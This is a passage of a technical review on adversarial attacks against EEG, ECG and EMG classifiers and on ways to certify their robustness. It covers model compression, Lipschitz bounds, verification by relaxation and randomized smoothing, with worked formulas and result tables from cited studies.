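To keep the rounding from weakening their attack, Rehman and Shafique attacked a simulated version of each 8-bit network that rounds its numbers but still has usable gradients. They also tried adversarial examples made on the full-precision network, which should have done more damage than the direct attack if the 8-bit networks were masking their gradients. These examples did slightly less damage, leaving 22.78% and 22.70% accuracy, compared with 22.57% and 22.52% for the direct attack. PGD was also at least as strong as FGSM at all four budgets, and adding steps did not strengthen it in a pilot test. These checks make severe masking unlikely, though an attack that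 uses no gradients, such as Square or a boundary attack, would have been a useful addition.

Pruning did have one effect. An adversarial example made on one version of a network transferred slightly less well to the other if one of them was half pruned. Rehman and Shafique measure this as transfer efficiency:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under the transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under a direct attack)

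A value of 1 means that the transferred attack is as good as a direct one.

| Transfer | EEGNet | ShallowConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision to 50% pruned | 0.963 | 0.897 |
| 50% pruned to full precision | 0.928 | 0.904 |
| Full precision to 8-bit (rounded after training) | 0.994 | 0.979 |
| 8-bit (rounded after training) to full precision | 0.997 | 0.996 |

The effect of pruning appeared in all nine people but was small, reducing the decoders' loss of accuracy by about 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Differences between the networks' gradients may explain it. For EEGNet, the gradients of the full-precision and half-pruned networks had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and their signs agreed for 86% of the input values, compared with 0.998 and 99% for the 8-bit version. FGSM and PGD use only the signs, so a perturbation made on the pruned network pushes some values the wrong way on the full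 one. Rehman and Shafique caution that this link is a correlation, and within single conditions it did not hold consistently from person to person.

They also ran the 8-bit networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded AI. The networks' predictions on the device matched those from the simulation in 95–98% of cases, with and without an attack. With compression, ShallowConvNet ran 26% faster and used 21% less power, but EEGNet took about twice as long because part of it still ran at full precision and the device had to keep converting between formats.

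These results mean that a manufacturer can get a good estimate of a compressed decoder's vulnerability by testing the full-precision version, and that a published full-precision model is nearly as useful to an attacker as the compressed one inside the device. Rehman and Shafique compressed only ordinarily trained networks, so it remains unknown whether an adversarially trained EEG decoder would stay robust after pruning or rounding.

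## What can be proved about a model's robustness?

For some models, researchers can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change the model's output for a given recording. That size is the recording's certified radius. Testing the model with attacks cannot establish it, because a better attack might succeed where PGD failed. Few such proofs exist for biosignals. The strongest ones apply to shallow ECG and EEG networks trained for single patients, and nobody appears to have published a useful certified radius for a standard decoder such as EEGNet.

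*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts certification methods into three families. Lipschitz networks limit how much a model's output can change when its input changes, randomised smoothing takes a vote among the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and relaxation methods calculate the range of values each unit in the network could take. Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing currently give the best guarantees against L2 perturbations. All three methods prove only that the model's answer stays the same within a certified radius of the input, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

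### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe prediction

Write m(x) for the list of scores that a network gives to the classes. The network's Lipschitz constant L limits how far these scores can move:

‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

Under an L2 budget of ε, the scores move by at most Lε. To change the answer, the attacker has to get another class past the top one. The most efficient way is to lower the top score by some amount a, raise the runner-up's score by the same amount and leave the others alone. This moves the list of scores by √(a² + a²) = √2 · a, so a is at most Lε/√2. The gap between the two scores shrinks by 2a, which is at most √2 · L · ε. The answer therefore cannot change if

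gap > √2 · L · ε

The certified radius is the gap between the model's top two scores divided by √2 · L, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. If L is 2 and the top two scores are 2.4 and 1.4, the radius is 1 / 2.83 = 0.35.

For a linear classifier, this calculation is exact. The four-sample classifier from the FGSM example has weights of 1, −2, 3 and −1, so L is their L2 norm, √15 ≈ 3.87. The classifier has one score instead of two, so the √2 drops out, and dividing its score of 0.4 by L gives a radius of 0.10 mV. An attacker with a slightly larger L2 budget can change the answer.

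Computing a deep network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which in practice means it takes far too long for all but tiny networks. The usual shortcut is to multiply together the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. This shortcut assumes that each layer's output always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

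Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the opposite. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100. But together the layers leave both inputs unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, and the certified radius is a hundred times too small. The error compounds with depth, so overestimating by a factor of three at each of five layers makes the product 243 times too large. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls the product "arbitrarily loose".

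### A check that could not fail

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) used this shortcut in the July 2026 audit of motor-imagery decoders. The audit computed L for the EEGNet decoders of nine people and checked whether the scores moved by no more than Lε. It also checked whether the gap between the top two scores exceeded √2 · L · ε, which would prove the answer safe.

| L2 budget | Accuracy under PGD | Decoders that passed the movement check | Trials certified by the gap |
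|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 9 of 9 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 48.5% | 9 of 9 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 9 of 9 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | 9 of 9 | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 9 of 9 | 0% |

The nine decoders lost almost 26 percentage points from their clean accuracy of 59.4% at a budget of 0.25, yet all nine passed the movement check. If L is a valid upper limit, no attack can move the scores further than Lε. Passing the check therefore shows only that L was computed correctly, and a decoder with an L a thousand times larger would also pass.

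The gap check addresses safety, but it certified no trials at any budget above zero. At a budget of 0.05, PGD overturned only about one in ten correct answers. Many of the others may have been safe, but the bound was too loose to prove it.

The attack results show roughly how loose the bound was. PGD overturned half of the correct answers at an L2 size of about 0.3, a figure interpolated between the attack budgets, so the true radius of a typical trial is at most about 0.3. The certified radius was below 0.05 for every trial.

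Bindra concludes that certificates can pass while accuracy collapses, and recommends reporting them alongside attacks. The recommendation is sensible, but the result is weaker evidence against certificates than the paper's title suggests, because the gap check already showed that nothing had been proved. Bindra also calls the problem "architecture-independent", because two older decoders also lost accuracy under PGD. But the audit did not certify those decoders, so their losses show only that attacks work on them.

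### EMG networks with a tight bound

One way to get a better bound is to train a network whose Lipschitz constant is easy to calculate. In *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks*, Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu do this by allowing only non-negative weights.

In an ordinary network, two paths from an input to an output can have opposite signs and cancel. If a unit on one path switches off, the cancellation disappears and the output becomes more sensitive to the input. A bound has to allow for every combination of units that are on and off. When no weight is negative, the paths can only add up, so the network is most sensitive when all its units are on. It then acts like a single matrix, the product of all the weight matrices, and

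L = ‖Wₘ · … · W₁‖ instead of ‖Wₘ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖

In the example with factors of 10 and 0.1, the new formula gives the correct value of 1 instead of 100.

The training method takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights back to values that are non-negative and keep L below a chosen limit. Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis, reports how large L had to be for a given accuracy on four public datasets. These are the results for the tightest constraint:

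| Gestures in the dataset | L at 75% accuracy | L at 85% accuracy | L at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 24 | 1.27 | 1.96 | – |
| 53 | 2.53 | 3.88 | – |

With the least effective constraint in the thesis, 95% accuracy on seven gestures required an L of 139,000 even with the exact calculation, compared with an L of 0.95 here.

Each certified radius depends on the size of the gaps between scores relative to L, so a small L alone does not make a network robust. Dividing the weights and biases of the last layer by ten divides both L and every gap by ten, which leaves each certified radius the same.

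The most robust network for seven gestures had an L of 0.87 and an accuracy of 92.95%, while the best conventional network reached 99.78%. The constrained network therefore makes about 32 times as many errors, although Neacșu writes that the method secures robustness "without sacrificing accuracy". The constrained network classifies a new window every 125 milliseconds, so it would make about 34 wrong decisions a minute, compared with about one for the conventional network at the same rate. A controller could remove many of these errors by averaging decisions.

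Neacșu attacked the constrained network and two conventional ones with five white-box methods, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. One conventional network was 92.99% accurate, almost the same as the constrained network, which makes the comparison fairer. The constrained network was more robust to the attacks and to noise added to the raw EMG. It also did better in a live test with ten volunteers.

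The guarantee covers the 64 numbers the network receives, not the EMG signal itself. These numbers, eight for each of the armband's electrodes, summarise a quarter of a second of signal. The bound limits how much the scores can change when the numbers change, but an attacker changes the voltages from which the numbers are calculated. If one of the numbers counted how often the signal crosses zero, for example, a tiny ripple around zero could change it a great deal. A guarantee for the signal would also need a bound on how much the numbers can change when the voltages change.

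### An ECG network that has only been tested

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, put a similar limit on part of an ECG network. Most of the network is an ordinary convolutional feature extractor. Near its end, the network weights each channel of features by how important it is for the predicted class, to suppress channels that mainly adversarial examples activate. The final classifier consists of units that compute

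output = the largest |featureᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If no feature changes by more than 0.1, the largest difference cannot change by more than 0.1. The classifier therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L-infinity norm.

This limit does not prove that the model is robust to changes in the ECG, because the feature extractor has no such limit. If the extractor turns a change of 0.01 in the signal into a change of 5 in the features, the scores may also change by 5. Chen and colleagues report no certified radius. Their evidence comes from tests on a network that they also trained on adversarial examples.

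On single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH dataset, the network's accuracy was 92.4% without an attack. Under PGD, it fell to 85.3% at a budget of 0.1, the budget used in training, then to 53.3% at 0.2 and 23.2% at 0.3. The paper's main score for robustness to PGD is 91.03%, defined as the clean accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy over budgets up to 0.3. The published accuracies give this score only if we take the square root of that product and average only over budgets up to 0.1. If we keep the square root but average over the full range, the score is about 78%.

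The results on 12-lead recordings show signs of gradient masking. At a budget of 0.01, PGD left accuracy at 84.9%, the same as on clean recordings. A version of FGSM with momentum lowered it to 61.3% at the same budget, so PGD had missed many harmful perturbations. Under smooth attacks, accuracy rose slightly as the budget grew. The final classifier may explain these results. Each unit's output depends only on the feature that differs most from its stored value, so the gradient is zero for all the others and is of little use to an attack.

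Without adversarial training, the network scored 53% for robustness to PGD on MIT-BIH, and an ordinary ResNet scored 57%. On the 12-lead recordings, the network scored 47% and the ResNet 18%, but masking may have inflated this advantage. A certified radius would have shown whether the advantage was real, because it does not depend on how well an attack works.

### Calculating every possible output

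Relaxation methods bound a network's outputs for all recordings within the budget at once. In the simplest version, each input value x becomes the range x ± ε. The method uses these ranges to calculate the range of each unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other class, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify the recording.

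The calculated ranges are usually too wide because units depend on one another. For example, if two units carry the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but subtracting their ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. Practical tools keep track of some of these dependencies, but the excess width still grows from layer to layer. Exact tools avoid this excess but take much longer. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) ran one on an image network with only 100 hidden units, and it failed to finish 954 of 1,800 checks within its ten-minute limit.

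Their own method makes a trained network easier to check by going through the layers and setting as many weights to zero as possible without changing any answer on a validation set. With fewer connections, less excess builds up.

Baninajjar and colleagues applied this to two medical tasks. For ECG, they trained a network for each of 14 people in MIT-BIH to tell normal from abnormal heartbeats. For EEG, they trained one for each of 23 patients to detect seizures from two pairs of electrodes. The modified ECG networks were as accurate as the originals (92.0%, compared with 91.5% for the originals), while the EEG networks lost some accuracy (82.5%, compared with 85.7%). Standard tools could then prove robustness for up to 34 times as many ECG recordings and up to 24 times as many EEG recordings as with the original networks.

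Such ratios are largest where the tools could prove almost nothing about the original network. In the paper's image test, the largest improvement was 76-fold, from 0.5% of images proved robust to 38%. The ECG and EEG improvements may also have started from similarly low percentages.

Still, these results come closest to certified radii for ECG and EEG, because the guarantee covers every input value the network receives. The largest L-infinity budgets tested were 0.2 for ECG and 0.01 for EEG, in the units of the network's input. The networks have only one or two convolutional layers and choose between two classes. The method probably would not scale to a foundation encoder, since the image networks became much harder to verify as they grew.

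### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of a recording, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how large a perturbation can be without changing the returned class.

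Suppose the top class wins a share p of the votes. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most votes cannot change. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the copies that vote for the top class from the rest. The share then falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

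R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This version assumes that all the other votes go to one other class. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives the more general formula, R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes.

For a motor-imagery trial of 24,750 standardised values, with σ = 0.1 and a 90% share of the votes for the top class, the radius is 0.13, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If the runner-up had only 5% of the votes, the radius would be 0.15.

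Rehman and Shafique's PGD attack could change every value by up to 0.005, so the L2 norm of the perturbation could reach 0.005 × √24,750 = 0.79, six times the certified radius of 0.13. Converted to an L-infinity bound, the guarantee covers changes of at most 0.13 / 157 = 0.0008 to each value. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, converting an L2 guarantee in this way can match the best certified L-infinity results.

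The guarantee looks more useful against L2 attacks. Bindra's PGD attack lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 11 points with an L2 budget of 0.10, so a guarantee with a radius of 0.13 would protect against it. The same guarantee would not protect against the template that steers a P300 speller, because that template has an L2 norm of 0.5 on each channel alone.

Robustness to ECG attacks is even harder to guarantee. A 30-second recording at 300 samples per second has 9,000 values. If the signal's standard deviation is 200 µV, changing each value by 10 µV gives an L2 norm of 4.7 times that standard deviation. To guarantee robustness to this change with a 90% vote, the noise would need a standard deviation 3.7 times that of the ECG.

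### The price of more noise

Raising σ increases the radius only if the top class keeps a large enough share of the votes. The table shows the radius for the same EEG trial at different noise levels, and the share of votes the top class would need for the radius to cover every perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.005.

| σ | L2 radius at a 90% share | Equivalent L-infinity budget | Share needed to cover 0.005 |
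|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.0008 | practically 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.0020 | 99.92% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.0041 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 1.28 | 0.0081 | 78% |

An ordinary EEGNet would fall far short of these shares. In Bindra's noise tests, it changed 16% of its answers at σ = 0.1 and 47% at σ = 0.25. A trial whose answer changed at those average rates would have a certified radius of about 0.10 at σ = 0.1 but only 0.02 at σ = 0.25, so more noise would weaken the guarantee. Training on noisy recordings should help, but as of December 2026 no published test of this on ECG or EEG appears to report certified radii.

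In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested randomized smoothing on other signals. They trained convolutional networks at several noise levels and certified their robustness using 1,000 noisy copies of each recording. The table compares the results for motion recordings and chlorine sensor readings.

| σ | Motion: average radius | Motion: accuracy | Chlorine: average radius | Chlorine: accuracy |
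|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 82.3% | 0.14 | 82.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 83.1% | 0.24 | 59.5% |
| 1.6 | 2.08 | 78.5% | 3.23 | 54.8% |

For motion, the radius grew ninefold, while accuracy fell by about four points. The chlorine network lost 27 points of accuracy, and its large final radius is misleading. All the networks and methods in the study ended up at 54–55% accuracy on this dataset, probably because they gave the same answer to almost every recording. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, but it can't tell recordings apart. The average radius also seems to include the radii of wrong answers, since it would otherwise have to be lower.

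Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test recordings that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that raising the noise level σ alone cannot keep improving this figure, because more noise causes more misclassifications and a larger radius helps only when the model classifies the recording correctly.

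Dong and colleagues also tried to make the votes clearer by averaging the network's scores over five fixed masks, each hiding about a tenth of the recording. At σ = 0.4, this more than doubled the chlorine network's radius, to 0.53–0.54, with little change in accuracy. But on a set of simulated signals, it reduced both.

EEG may be harder to certify than either of these signals, because EEG recordings can be much longer than the ones in the study, which have at most 300 values. An L2 radius of 0.81 covers an L-infinity change of 0.047 on 300 values but only 0.005 on 24,750. But a network that reads a long recording can average out more of the noise, so it may tolerate a higher σ.

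Smoothing also causes a delay, because the network must classify many copies of each signal. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it from a limited number of copies and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if every copy gets the same label, a small number of copies cannot prove that p is very close to 1. The table gives the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify with 99.9% confidence, and the time the vote would take if the network needed one millisecond per copy.

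| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 10 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 100 seconds |

The score that *CPR* reports for randomised smoothing measures robustness to one attack and is not a guarantee. *CPR* rejects the method as too slow for real-time monitoring. This is true when certifying the largest radii, but processing many noisy copies in parallel would shorten the time. A device could also vote over 100 noisy copies during use, while its maker certifies a set of test recordings in advance with 100,000 copies of each.
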